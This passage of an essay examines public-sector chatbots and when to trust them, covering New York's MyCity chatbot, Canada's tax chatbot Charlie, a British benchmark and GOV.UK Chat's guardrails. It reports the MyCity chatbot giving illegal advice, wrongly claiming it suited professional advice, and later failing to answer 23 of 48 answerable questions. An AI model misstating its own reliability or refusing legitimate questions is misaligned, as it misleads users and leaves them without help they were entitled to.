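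A 2025 California statute, AB 316, bars one of the defences. In civil claims over harm from AI, a defendant that developed, modified or used the system cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and comparative fault, which is the claimant's or someone else's share of the blame. An airline in Air Canada's position could therefore still argue that the customer should have clicked on the link.

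## New York City's business chatbot and answers that carry a disclaimer

On 16 October 2023, New York City's mayor, Eric Adams, announced a chatbot for people who ran a business in the city or wanted to start one. It was part of MyCity, a website meant to bring the city's services together, and ran on Microsoft's Azure AI service. According to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan For Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use* (2023), the chatbot would give business owners "actionable and trusted information" from more than 2,000 city web pages, on subjects such as complying with regulations and avoiding fines. The announcement described it as a pilot in its beta phase, meaning the city had released it while still testing it.

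Five months later, reporters asked the chatbot ordinary business questions. Their investigation came out on 29 March 2024, and a later reprint, The Markup's *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law By This NYC AI Chatbot* (2026), compares the answers with the law. The chatbot said employers could take a cut of their workers' tips. They can't, although they can sometimes count tips towards the minimum wage. The chatbot also said a restaurant could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids to protect customers without bank accounts. It said landlords need not accept tenants who pay with Section 8 vouchers, a federal rent subsidy. City law forbids landlords to reject tenants because of their source of income, except in some small buildings where the landlord or a family member lives.

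Rosalind Black, a housing director at Legal Services NYC, then tried the chatbot. It answered that locking out a tenant was legal and that landlords could charge any rent. The reporters could not find out whether anyone had acted on such answers.

The city left the chatbot online. Adams promised at a press conference on 2 April that his staff would fix the problems and build "the best chatbot system on the globe". According to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence It's Encouraging Illegal Behavior* (2024), the city had by then quietly rewritten the warning on the page. It had previously warned that the chatbot "may occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased content". It now called the chatbot a beta product, asked users always to double-check its information, and told them not to use its responses "as legal or professional advice".

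If a deployer asserts what its channel tells the public, as Air Canada did, then New York City asserted that employers may take tips. The city also warned people that its assertions might be wrong. Whether that was proper depends partly on what any speaker needs before asserting something and partly on what a warning can change.

### Three norms of assertion

A norm of assertion is the condition a speaker must meet to assert something properly. The best known is Timothy Williamson's knowledge norm, which says that one should assert something only if one knows it. This would explain why people often respond to a claim by asking "How do you know?", taking for granted that the speaker does know. It would also explain why it seems wrong to tell a friend flatly, based only on the odds, that her lottery ticket has lost.

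Lackey (2007), in *Norms of Assertion*, rejects the knowledge norm because speakers sometimes assert things they do not know without deserving criticism. One of her examples is Stella, a schoolteacher who rejects evolution on religious grounds but teaches it because she recognizes that the evidence supports it. Stella does not believe what she tells her pupils, so she does not know it, yet she seems to be doing her job well. Lackey proposes instead that a speaker should assert something only if it is reasonable for her to believe it and she asserts it at least partly for that reason. This norm suits institutions because we can apply it to a city without settling whether the city has beliefs of its own.

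*Assertion is Weak* (Mandelkern and Dorst 2022) sets a much lower standard for assertion. Suppose Claire buys 500 of the 2,000 tickets in an office lottery and 1,500 colleagues buy one each. If somebody asks who will win, "It'll be Claire" is a natural answer, even though her chance is one in four. On their view, speakers should state the strongest thing they believe about the question, and they believe something if it is part of their best guess. A good guess balances being likely to be right against being informative. They also doubt the evidence for the knowledge norm. You can properly tell a friend who plans to retire on her lottery winnings that she won't win. And "How do you know?" would be a silly reply to someone who has just admitted that he doesn't know and then gave his opinion because he was pressed for it.

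The voucher question is a good test of these norms because the chatbot gave contradictory answers to it. It once told a reporter, correctly, that landlords had to accept vouchers. When ten Markup staff members asked the same question, it told all ten that landlords did not have to.

If the city was the speaker, the ten wrong answers violated all three norms. The city could not know the answers were true, because they were false. It could not reasonably believe them, because they contradicted its own law. They were not its best guess either, because the officials responsible for the rule would have answered correctly. Mandelkern and Dorst allow speakers to assert things on weak evidence, but not things they disbelieve.

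The norms lead to different verdicts on the chatbot's correct answer. New York knew that landlords had to accept vouchers, so the answer met both the knowledge norm and the weaker norm. Lackey's norm is harder to meet, because it requires that the city's good reasons for believing the rule helped produce the answer. They may have, if the chatbot was drawing on a city page that stated the rule. But the city had the same reasons on the other ten occasions, and they did not prevent the wrong answer. Lackey's norm seems to give the better verdict, because the reporter who got the correct answer was lucky, and the city has not done what it should if it tells people the truth only by luck.

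If the chatbot is taken as the speaker, the right answer now fails the knowledge norm too, because a source that gets a question wrong ten times out of eleven does not know the answer the one time it gets it right. Under the weak norm, if the chatbot's best guess is whatever it answers most often, the ten wrong answers, that landlords could refuse vouchers, were proper and the right one was not. Mandelkern and Dorst were writing about people, and they need not accept that a chatbot's usual output is its belief. Still, a source's best guess is of little use to a landlord unless the source is good at guessing.

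Williamson's and Lackey's norms give the same verdict on each false statement among these answers, but they would differ in another case. Suppose a shopkeeper asks about a rule so obscure that no official has a view on it, and tests have shown that the chatbot gets 99 out of 100 such questions right. If its answer to the shopkeeper is false, Lackey's norm still permits it, because the city had good reason to believe it. Williamson's knowledge norm does not, though its defenders can add that the city has an excuse. Ordinary speakers seem to side with Williamson when the speaker is a person. In experiments that John Turri published in 2013, participants judged that a person should not make a false statement even when she had good evidence for it.

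The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation’s MyCity System* (2025) recommended that the technology office deliberately probe the city's business chatbot for flaws. The office replied that it already did so and sent a one-page summary of a 2023 test. The summary had too little detail for the auditors to tell whether the testers had looked for inaccurate answers.

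Mandelkern and Dorst's theory doesn't help the city much either, because they think the standard for assertion varies with the situation. A grocery clerk who is fairly sure where the squash is can simply tell a customer, but a witness under oath should be much more careful. If someone urgently needs to deposit a cheque and asks whether the bank is open, a person who isn't sure should say "I think it's open." An employer who asks about tips is more like the person with the cheque than the grocery customer. The city had also set a high standard itself by promising trusted information that would help the employer avoid fines. The warning on the page can be understood as an attempt to lower that standard.

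### Experts who pass on what others tell them

Some speakers may need more than knowledge to make an assertion properly. In 2011, Lackey argued that experts should not make assertions in their own field if their knowledge is second-hand and isolated, meaning that it comes entirely from someone else's word and they know almost nothing else relevant. Bird and Hills (2024), in *Expert Assertion and Knowledge*, quote her main example in full before disputing it. Matilda, an experienced oncologist, has a day off when the scans of her patient Derek arrive. Nancy, a competent medical student, reviews them and has time to tell Matilda only that the diagnosis is pancreatic cancer. Matilda then tells Derek the diagnosis.

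Lackey accepts that Matilda may know Derek's diagnosis, but thinks she should not assert it because she can't explain or justify it. As his oncologist, she ought to be able to do so at least in part. The same objection seems to apply with more force to a chatbot that repeats city rules without understanding any of them.

Bird and Hills think Lackey is wrong about Matilda. They describe a haematologist whose laboratory analyses straightforward blood tests and sends her only the results, but forwards the underlying data in difficult cases so that she can interpret it. When a routine result shows anaemia, she surely may tell the patient that he is anaemic. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, gave the public many figures and findings that others had produced. His critics did not object that he had not worked them out himself. Science could hardly function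 if experts could report only what they had worked out themselves.

They add that Lackey's rule leads to an absurd conversation. Matilda could tell Derek that Nancy knows he has cancer and agree that whatever Nancy knows is true, but she would then have to refuse to tell him whether he has cancer.

These replies are convincing where a fact passes from one person to another unchanged, and they suggest that an official channel does nothing wrong merely by relaying what others have found. But the haematologist's statement is proper because the laboratory behind her is highly reliable on easy cases and refers the hard ones elsewhere. A city could build a similar channel, with software answering routine questions and staff taking the rest. The voucher answers had no such support. This was an easy question about a basic rule, and the chatbot gave ten people in a row the wrong answer without any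 sign of difficulty.

Bird and Hills also use another of Lackey's examples to explain why some people share her reaction. A congressional committee investigating the Challenger space shuttle disaster calls a NASA manager, who repeats what a colleague told him that morning. His credentials show that he is a good judge of engineering, but not that he can tell which informants to trust. The committee may therefore learn the truth without being in a position to know that it has. Business owners were in a similar position with New York, because the city's authority over its rules was good evidence that its officials knew those rules but very little evidence that they knew how to choose a chatbot.

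Carter and Gordon (2011), in *Norms of Assertion*, think the problem is instead that Matilda lacks understanding, which some assertions require. Bird and Hills disagree with them about medicine but leave the possibility open for ethics and art, where people may need to reach their own judgement. Business advice seems to require understanding in some cases but not in others. A source can correctly report that shops must accept cash even if it doesn't understand why. But if a landlord asks whether he must accept a particular tenant, a good adviser will realize that the size of the building matters and ask whether he lives in it.

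The auditors' tests in 2025 suggest that the chatbot was far from this. It gave no useful answer to "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old", but a detailed one when they changed the last words to "5 year old kid". Its answers could also depend on whether a user typed "NYC" or "nyc". A clerk who understood the question would have answered both versions alike. The Comptroller's office pointed out that such failures could most affect people with learning disabilities and those who speak English as a second language. So Lackey's argument does not rule out an official channel that passes on information it does not understand, but it gives a city good reason to keep such a channel away from advice about individual cases.

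### "You may do this, but this may be wrong"

The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is raining" is absurd to assert, although it could easily be true (Moore's paradox). "It is raining, but I don't know that it is" sounds almost as bad. According to the knowledge norm, this is because a speaker must know the first half to assert it, and in the second half she admits that she doesn't. "You may take a cut of your workers' tips, but this may be wrong" appears to have the same fault.

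Mandelkern and Dorst reply that such sentences still sound wrong when the doubt is minute, as in "John will bring Indian, but there's the tiniest chance that he won't." Yet hardly anyone thinks that speakers must be absolutely certain of what they assert. They tentatively suggest that speakers must act as if they were certain while making an assertion. They admit that they do not know why there should be such a rule, but it fits the fact that the oddness disappears when the speaker expresses the doubt separately. For example, a quiz contestant can answer that a war started in 1760 and then add that she doesn't know if that's right.

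New York kept its doubts separate in this way, with the warning on the page and the answers in the chat, so the combination was not absurd. An author can say in a preface that a book is bound to contain mistakes and still stand by every sentence in it. The city could likewise admit that some of the chatbot's answers were false and still assert each one without contradicting itself. But this also means that the city did not retract any answer by giving a general warning. If an employer read that the chatbot "may occasionally" be wrong and then read that he could take tips, the city had still told him that he could.

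The instruction not to use the answers as legal or professional advice went further, because it ruled out relying on them for some purposes. If the city meant it, the city was close to withdrawing its assertions about the law, and the chatbot could offer only hints about what to look up. But the chatbot contradicted this when a reporter asked on 2 April whether it was suitable for professional business advice. It replied, "Yes, you can use this bot for professional business advice." A user who had read both statements would have had to decide which of the city's statements to believe.

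A warning can also matter as evidence. It helps a user if it gives her a reason to doubt an answer that is strong and specific enough to act on. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, of which ten are wrong. From a notice on the page, she can learn at most that any given answer has a one in ten chance of being wrong. The notice gives her no more reason to doubt the answer about tips than the answer about cash, so she must either check all 100 answers or risk relying on a wrong one.

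Suppose that ten of the chatbot's 100 answers are wrong, and that it attaches a hedge, such as "I'm not sure about this", to 20 answers, including eight of the wrong ones. A hedged answer then has a 40 per cent chance of being wrong, compared with 2.5 per cent (two in 80) for an unhedged one. A user who checked only the 20 hedged answers would catch eight of the ten errors. A hedge can be more useful if it gives the reason for the doubt. A landlord who reads "this may not apply if you live in the building" knows what to look up.

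The hedges help users only if they appear in the answers that contain errors. If the chatbot hedged every answer, the hedges would help no more than the notice on the page. If it hedged at random, users would trust the unhedged answers more than they should. When reporters asked the MyCity chatbot whether tenants could withhold rent from a landlord who failed to make repairs, it stated in one reply that it was "an AI language model" and "not a lawyer". That was equally true of every other answer, so it gave users no particular reason to doubt this one.

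A general notice can also be useful if it is informative enough. A warning that the chatbot often gives wrong answers about housing law would have given landlords a good reason to ignore its answers about vouchers. The word "occasionally" in the actual notice gave them only a weak reason, and was badly misleading on the voucher question.

By 2025 the city had accuracy figures it could have used in the disclaimer. Its technology office claimed that more than 95 per cent of the chatbot's answers were accurate. The Comptroller's office found that this calculation left out some of the questions people had asked, and that including them all would have given weekly rates between 84.8 and 92.7 per cent for August 2025. The city also excluded answers its own staff had marked "Room for Improvement". Even these figures would have been more informative to a business owner than the word "occasionally",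 although an average over all subjects could still hide a very high error rate on one of them.

### Whether a warning makes it fair

The city argued that it had been open with users. Engadget's *NYC’s business chatbot is reportedly doling out dangerously inaccurate information* quotes Leslie Brown, a spokesperson for the technology office, who called the chatbot a "clearly marked pilot beta product" and pointed out that the site told users of the risks and encouraged them to double-check. She also told The Markup that the chatbot had already given thousands of people timely and accurate answers. Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small business, stressed that it could help people at any hour without putting them on hold. Many small businesses have no lawyer to ask, and without the chatbot some of their owners would probably have had to guess. The city later required visitors to accept the chatbot's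 limitations before using it. On this view, the city made a reasonable offer of quick but imperfect help, which adults were free to refuse.

The disclaimer is a poor defence of a chatbot that the city had advertised as a source of trusted information on complying with the law. The chatbot's page described it as "trained to provide you official NYC Business information". Someone who follows the advice not to use it for legal questions can't use it for much of what the city offered. Entrepreneur found the disclaimer at the bottom of the page, while the chatbot had a prominent place on the city's business homepage. The advice to check answers against the links was also hard to follow, because the chatbot often supplied no links.

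Kim told a panel in March 2024 that "trust is the most important thing" when governments use AI. He mentioned Air Canada's chatbot and added, "That can't happen to government." It is unfair for an institution to ask for people's trust when attracting users and then, when answering complaints, tell them not to rely on it.

Another weakness of the defence is that a warning, however well worded, can make things fairer only for the people who receive it. If an employer acts on the answer about tips, his workers lose the money, and if a landlord acts on the answer about vouchers, a tenant loses a home. Neither the workers nor the tenant saw the disclaimer or agreed to bear the risk. The employer may not even mind the mistake, since it benefits him.

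Adams's chief adviser, Ingrid Lewis-Martin, compared the chatbot to the early days of MapQuest, an online map service that gave bad directions at first and later became much better. The comparison is partly fair, because developers learn from users' mistakes, and the city improved some answers. The city also seems to have restricted the questions the chatbot would take. But a driver usually discovers a wrong turn during the trip, while an employer may go on taking workers' tips until one of them brings a claim. NYU Tandon's *NYC’s AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* reports that Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at the university, called the decision to leave the chatbot online "reckless and irresponsible".

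The comparison also assumes that the trial period will end. At the end of 2025, more than two years after the launch, officials told the Comptroller's auditors that they had no plans to take the chatbot out of beta testing. It was still giving inconsistent answers and had also begun to refuse too often. In one sample, it failed to answer 23 of 48 questions that it should have answered. Refusing is better than misstating the law, but the people who asked still had to look elsewhere.

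The city's method of collecting feedback from users was also weak. People asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025, but only 70 answers received a thumbs up or thumbs down, and 50 of those ratings were negative. The technology office counted negative ratings as a share of all answers, which lowered the figure to about 2 per cent. The Comptroller's office objected that this treated everyone who gave no rating as satisfied. But the people who did rate answers were probably not typical users. Ratings are also a poor measure of accuracy, because an employer who is pleased to be told, wrongly, that he can keep his workers' tips has no reason to complain.

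Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, shut down the chatbot mainly to save money. In January 2026, while explaining a $12 billion gap in the city's budget, he called it "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. A member of his transition team had found the chatbot through the original reporting, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot we caught telling businesses* (2026). By 4 February the city had taken it down and left a notice that its "beta test has ended".

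In October 2026, Mamdani's administration proposed a rule for companies that use automated customer service. Sundaram (2026) reports in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* that businesses would have to disclose that they were using such a system, avoid repeatedly giving customers irrelevant or incorrect information, and let them talk to a person instead. Posting a notice that the chatbot might be wrong would not be enough to comply.

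## Canada's tax chatbot and whether official status shows reliability

New York's business owners had an obvious reason to believe the city's chatbot, because the city ran it. That is a good reason only if official channels tend to be more accurate than the other sources people would consult. In 2025, Canada's federal auditors ran a very small test of this. They asked the tax agency's chatbot and publicly available AI tools the same tax questions, and the agency's chatbot did worse.

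### The audit

The Canada Revenue Agency received more than 32 million calls in the year to March 2025, and about 10 million reached an agent. Callers who chose to speak to an agent waited 31 minutes on average. The agency sent about 8.6 million calls to an automated service without offering an agent. Anyone with a simple question therefore had good reason to try Charlie, the chatbot on the agency's website, which gives general information about taxes and benefits but cannot answer questions about individual accounts.

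The Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025) describes two tests of the agency's human staff. Between February and May 2025, auditors made 167 calls and asked general tax questions that don't depend on the caller's records. They also listened to 153 recordings of real calls, 51 on each of three subjects. The table gives the share of accurate answers.

| Subject | Auditors' general questions | Real callers' general questions | Real callers' questions about their own accounts |
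|---|---|---|---|
| Individual taxes | 17% | 50% | 93% |
| Benefits | 56% | 89% | 98% |
| Business taxes | 54% | 80% | 71% |

The 17 per cent figure covers only the auditors' own questions, and general questions make up about a fifth of the calls that agents answer. CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025) misread the figure, reporting that agents gave accurate answers to fewer than one in five callers about personal income taxes. The recordings show better results, but the 50 per cent probably comes from only about ten calls. Many of the questions about accounts concerned trouble with the agency's online portal, so the high scores on those questions don't show that agents knew much tax law.

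Even so, the audit weakens one of the usual reasons for believing a human official, which is that supervisors check her work. The agency had reported accuracy and quality rates above 87 per cent since 2019, and its reviewers listened to more than 132,000 calls in 2024–25. When the auditors re-examined 51 of these reviews, they mostly agreed about accuracy but found many answers incomplete. The reviewers had passed every business-tax call in the sample as accurate and complete, but the auditors found that only half were complete. Accuracy and completeness together counted for 9 per cent of an agent's performance score, while keeping calls short and sticking to the schedule counted for 45 per cent.

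The agency accepted the findings. According to Canada Revenue Agency's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025), it was already carrying out a 100-day improvement plan that would end on 11 December 2025. Canada Revenue Agency's *The Minister of Finance and National Revenue and the Secretary of State* (2025) lists the plan's aims as more call-centre capacity, more online self-service, faster modernization and attention to the root causes of poor service. In its reply to the auditors, the agency promised that by September 2026 it would finish a review that would give accuracy more weight in judging agents. To save money, it had also cut the number of calls it reviewed for each agent from eight a month to five. It planned to expand the topics covered by a second, generative chatbot that it was still testing.

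### What six questions can show

The auditors asked Charlie six questions, two on each subject, and it answered two correctly. Other public AI tools, which the auditors do not name, answered five correctly. CFJC Today describes Charlie as rule-based, which means it follows rules people wrote and does not compose new text. The test therefore compared an older technology with a newer one as much as an official source with unofficial ones.

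Six questions are too few to estimate Charlie's overall accuracy with any precision. If they were a random sample of what people ask, the exact 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 4 per cent to 78 per cent. Even a chatbot that was right 78 per cent of the time would get two or fewer of six questions right in about one test in 40. The interval for the other tools combined runs from about 36 per cent to over 99 per cent, so it overlaps widely with Charlie's. The auditors would have needed about 350 questions to narrow Charlie's interval to a width of ten percentage points.

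The ranking of Charlie against the other tools is no more certain. Suppose they differed on exactly three questions, and the other tools were right each time. If Charlie and the other tools were equally accurate, each difference would be equally likely to favour either side, and all three would favour the same side one time in four.

The test does count against any claim that Charlie was highly accurate. A chatbot that answered 95 per cent of such questions correctly would get four or more out of six wrong only about once in 12,000 tests. The auditors might have picked unusually hard questions, but then the other tools would probably have done badly too.

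### A larger test in Britain

The Open Data Institute, a London research organisation, has run a much larger test of general-purpose language models on questions about British public services (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026, *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*). The researchers collected 2,781 pages from GOV.UK, the British government's website. They had a language model write 22,066 questions that the pages answer, in the loose style of internet forum posts, along with the correct answers. So far, seven models have each answered 7,355 of these questions and four versions of ChatGPT have each answered 500, all without searching the web.

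A smaller language model then split each answer into separate claims and checked them against the correct answer. Precision (P) is the share of a model's claims that the checker accepts. Recall (R) is the number of accepted claims divided by the number of facts in the correct answer, capped at 1. The score is 2PR / (P + R), which is high only if both are high. For example, if the correct answer contains 10 facts and the checker accepts 9 of a model's 12 claims, precision is 0.75, recall is 0.9 and the score is about 0.82.

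The models' average scores ranged from 0.75 to 0.87. Their median scores were higher, from 0.86 to 0.96, because most answers were good and a minority were very bad. ChatGPT 5.2 had a median of 0.96 but an average of 0.81. Someone who had received several good answers from it would have had no warning of a bad one. The Open Data Institute gives an example involving Guardian's Allowance, a payment for people raising a child whose parents have died. One model told such a person that they could claim it only if they were the guardian of a child who had died.

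The models almost never admitted that they did not know. A detector flagged at most 1.4 per cent of their answers as refusals or admissions of ignorance, and some of those flags were wrong, since it misread about one proper answer in 150. They also wrote far more than the official answers contained, adding between five and 17 claims on average. When the researchers showed them examples of the shorter style, six models made fewer claims, but five of those six also scored lower.

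These scores are rough. The test is too strict in one way, because a true statement that was missing from the correct answer could count as an error. The checker may also have been too lenient. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the highest average even though it made about 17 more claims per answer than the correct answers contained. A score of 0.87 means the checker accepted roughly three-quarters of those claims, which must have included many that went beyond the short text it was comparing them with. However, the researchers compared 100 outputs with human judgements and found only minor differences. The models date from early 2026 or before, and several are small, so newer ones would probably do better.

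The study tested no official channel, but it describes the alternatives people have, which are usually right and occasionally badly wrong. Charlie seems to have been worse than these alternatives. The British government's assistant is apparently better, since *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that it beats widely used consumer assistants on government questions, and Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* puts its claimed accuracy in tests at 90 per cent. Because these results are so mixed, users can infer little about a channel's accuracy from its official status alone.

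### How a layperson can judge a source

A taxpayer who gets one answer from Charlie and a different one from another chatbot has to choose between them without knowing tax law. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson can make such a choice between two human experts. He rejects Hardwig's description of such trust as blind and lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson may have about the experts themselves:

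- the arguments that each expert gives, including how well each answers the other's points
- agreement from other experts
- assessments by people qualified to judge experts, including degrees and licences
- signs of interest or bias
- the expert's record of past success.

An official label is most like a licence. Goldman thinks a licence has value because established experts have judged that the holder knows the subject. A label on a chatbot shows that the agency decided to publish it, possibly without much testing. As in New York, knowing the rules does not make an institution a good judge of chatbots. The tax agency had far more experience judging its own staff's answers, yet its reviewers regularly missed incomplete ones.

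Official status is also some evidence about motives. Goldman cites research on new cancer drugs in which 38 per cent of studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. A tax agency has no product to sell, which is a point in its favour. But it does have an interest in people using its chatbot, because each question Charlie takes may save a telephone call, whether or not the answer is right.

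Agreement between sources is easy to overrate. Goldman shows that it adds support only if the second source is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when it is wrong. If a chatbot answers 80 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly, a taxpayer with no opinion of his own should be 80 per cent confident in its answer. If a second chatbot is equally accurate, makes unrelated mistakes and gives the same answer, his confidence should rise to 94 per cent. If the second only copies the first, his confidence should stay at 80 per cent. A guru's followers add no support for the same reason, since they agree with him whether he is right or wrong. Agreement between Charlie and the telephone agents may also add no support if both rely on the same out-of-date guidance, although a second opinion would still help if one of them had misread correct guidance.

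The official label gives taxpayers no arguments to assess, and Charlie's replies were brief and gave little context. The label also gives them no record of past success, which Goldman thinks may be the best evidence of all. He notes that laypeople can often check a prediction later even if they could not have made it. Most people could not predict an eclipse a century ahead, but anyone there on the day can see whether it happens. Similarly, a taxpayer may learn that an answer was wrong when the agency assesses his return. But he will see too few outcomes to build up a record himself, so somebody else has to test the chatbot and publish the results.

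Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots*, is more pessimistic than Goldman. He argues that chatbots defeat the strategies people normally use to decide whether to believe something online. One strategy is to judge whether the writer sounds like an expert. This works fairly well with people, because someone who can write like a physicist has usually learned some physics, but a language model can reproduce the style without the knowledge. Another is to ask whether a claim is plausible. This still helps readers reject absurd answers, but a plausible answer from a chatbot deserves less credit than one from a person, because the chatbot does not distinguish its guesses from its assertions.

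Another strategy is to test a source on things the reader already knows. This makes sense for a person or a reference book, because it would be a coincidence if the source's knowledge ran out exactly where the reader's did. Magnus asked ChatGPT about a much-discussed argument in the philosophy of science and got a fairly good answer. He then asked about a related thesis that only a handful of papers mention by name, and the answers were often terrible. A taxpayer who checks that a chatbot knows the filing deadline has therefore learned little about whether it knows the rules on moving expenses. According to Magnus, comparing several chatbots is not much help, and a reader who compares a chatbot with traditional sources might as well go straight to those sources.

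The remaining strategy, authority, is the closest to trusting an official label. Magnus argues that a chatbot cannot be an authority because it models only how people write, not the world they write about. This argument applies poorly to Charlie, since people wrote its rules and could have put their knowledge into them. It also matters less than it seems to for language models, because a taxpayer needs the source to be right, and a test can measure how often it is right without establishing whether it models the world.

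Magnus doubts that such a measurement would mean much, because a chatbot's accuracy depends on the topic and the wording of the question, and its developers keep changing it. The uneven scores in the British study support him. But these are reasons to test each topic separately and retest after every change. A tax agency can do that more easily than the maker of a general-purpose chatbot, because it covers one subject and has some control over when its system changes.

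### When deferring beats judging for oneself

Even if a taxpayer had good evidence that a source was accurate, he would still have to decide how much weight to give his own opinion. Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, argues that he should give it none. When someone is an authority for him, her belief is a reason for him to believe the same thing, and it replaces his other reasons instead of adding to them. Zagzebski calls this pre-emption.

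Zagzebski takes the idea from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. According to Raz, the normal way to show that someone has authority over a person is to show that the person will act better on the reasons he already has by following that authority's directives than by weighing those reasons himself. Zagzebski applies the same test to belief. Another person's belief has authority for me if I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing what she believes than by trying to work it out myself. A second version of the test asks whether I am more likely to form a belief that will survive my own later reflection.

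A numerical example helps explain why a taxpayer might replace his own reasons with an adviser's answer. Suppose the adviser is right about 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions, the taxpayer working alone is right about 60, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on about 42 questions, and the adviser will be right on about 36 of those. If the taxpayer sides with himself whenever they disagree, he gives up 36 correct answers to gain six. If he does so only when he feels confident, he gains only if most of those cases are among the six he got right.

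Critics of pre-emption think that an authority's word is one strong reason among others. If a chatbot told a taxpayer that he owed three times his income, he should use his own judgement to reject the answer. A defender of pre-emption can reply that such an answer is evidence that the chatbot is not an authority on this question. That seems right, but the taxpayer must then keep relying on some of his own reasons to notice when he should stop deferring.

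Zagzebski's view helps official channels in one way, because it does not require an authority to be a person. Baril, in *Epistemic Authority*, a review of the book in which Zagzebski developed the theory, reports that Zagzebski counts thermometers and satellite navigation systems as authorities. A chatbot could therefore be an authority even if it cannot assert anything, but its results would have to justify that status. Zagzebski's general presumption in favour of other people's beliefs depends on their having faculties like one's own, and a chatbot does not obviously have them. Baril doubts the argument even for people. Zagzebski holds that people trust themselves because distrust would leave their minds in conflict, and Baril objects that this gives them no reason to trust a stranger, however similar the stranger's faculties are.

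Canada's tax agents correctly answered 17 per cent of the auditors' general questions about individual taxes, and many callers could probably have done better by reading the agency's website. On questions about callers' own tax accounts, agents were right 93 per cent of the time, and they could see records that the callers could not. Most people should therefore defer to agents about their accounts but be much more cautious about general rules. Agents have the same official status in both cases, so that status cannot be what makes deferring to them sensible.

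The audit does not settle whether users should defer to Charlie. Someone who would be right half the time on her own cannot tell whether deferring would help, because the chatbot's accuracy may be anywhere between 4 and 78 per cent. The answer also depends on her alternatives. Working something out for herself can include asking another chatbot, and if the others really are right about five times in six, Charlie has no authority for anyone who can use them.

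People may defer to Charlie anyway because the agency has the kind of authority Raz was writing about. It can require people to file returns and pay what they owe, however well or badly its chatbot explains the rules. But people can easily assume that a body entitled to enforce the rules will also describe them correctly.

The main difficulty with Zagzebski's condition is that users can rarely tell whether it is met. A caller would have to know how often the agency is right about questions like his and how often he would be right himself. Few people know their own rate, and the agency's can be misleading. Before the audit, a careful caller might have found the agency's own rates of over 87 per cent and concluded that he should defer, even on the questions where agents did worst.

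Whether that caller was justified depends on how one reads the condition. Zagzebski states it in terms of his conscientious judgement, and by that standard he did nothing wrong. Baril notes that Zagzebski ultimately also appeals to whether deferring would in fact give the better result. By that standard he was unjustified, though he had no way to find out. The first reading is fairer to the caller because he cannot test the agency's answers. The agency should apply the second to itself because it can test them.

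None of this shows that the condition is wrong. A patient is better off deferring to a good doctor whether or not he can prove that she is good. So someone other than the user must measure reliability. On Goldman's account, a layperson can rely on an examiner's assessment without understanding the subject, if he has reason to think the examiner is competent and independent. An auditor general is a good candidate for this role. A chatbot could also help by declining to answer questions it is likely to get wrong, but the models in the British study hardly ever did.

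However, the auditors' result of two out of six applies only to Charlie as it was in 2025, not to the agency's generative chatbot. A taxpayer who read the audit and switched to the newer chatbot would again have only the agency's name as a reason to trust it, unless the agency had published test results.

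## GOV.UK Chat and whether an answer inherits the authority of its source

The British government has published test results for its assistant, GOV.UK Chat, and it offers the source of the answers as a second reason to believe them. The assistant writes its answers from pages on GOV.UK, the government's website, where departments explain the rules on subjects such as tax and passports, and it links to those pages under each answer. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the website, wrote in *We’re running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024) that drawing on the website meant "users can trust the answer comes from government".

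Most people have good reason to trust GOV.UK pages. But an answer can be based on a correct page and still be wrong, so whether it deserves the same trust depends on how GOV.UK Chat produces it from the page.

### How the assistant produces an answer

GOV.UK Chat uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system first finds relevant documents and a language model then writes an answer from them. *GOV.UK Chat*, a transparency record that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published in October 2025, puts GOV.UK at more than 700,000 pages. Before anyone asks a question, GDS filters out pages that are likely to contain personal data or are otherwise unsuitable, which leaves about 100,000. Software splits these into roughly 700,000 passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a department changes a page, the collection receives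 the new version.

The transparency record and GDS's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describe what happens next:

1. The user types a question into the GOV.UK app. Software rejects it if it contains a phone number, email address or card number, and a language model looks for attempts to trick the system.
2. A language model decides what kind of message it is, such as a greeting, a request for advice or a question that official guidance can answer. If the question is ambiguous, the assistant can ask the user to clarify it.
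3. Search software finds the passages closest in meaning to the question and favours the more current and relevant types of document.
4. One of Anthropic's Claude models drafts an answer from those passages, under instructions to ignore what it learned in training.
5. A language model checks the draft against a set of rules and can block it.
6. The user receives the answer, with links to the pages behind it.

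*GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, the developers' documentation, describes the check in step 5 as a search for content that GDS wants to exclude, such as personal data, advice on anything illegal and political rhetoric. The rules seem to go a little further, since the assistant told one tester that a blocked draft might have been unclear or misleading. Although the check is easy to mistake for a test of whether the answer is true, a clear and polite draft that leaves out an important exception could easily pass.

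The instruction in step 4 also cannot guarantee that the model uses only official material. In the comments under GDS's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024), a reader asked how GDS had kept the first prototype to the website's content. Matthew Gregory, GDS's lead data scientist, replied that the instructions made it rely "mainly" on the pages. GDS now describes the assistant as drawing exclusively on official guidance. That is true of the passages it retrieves, but the model that rewrites them can still draw on what it learned in training.

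### What the pilots measured

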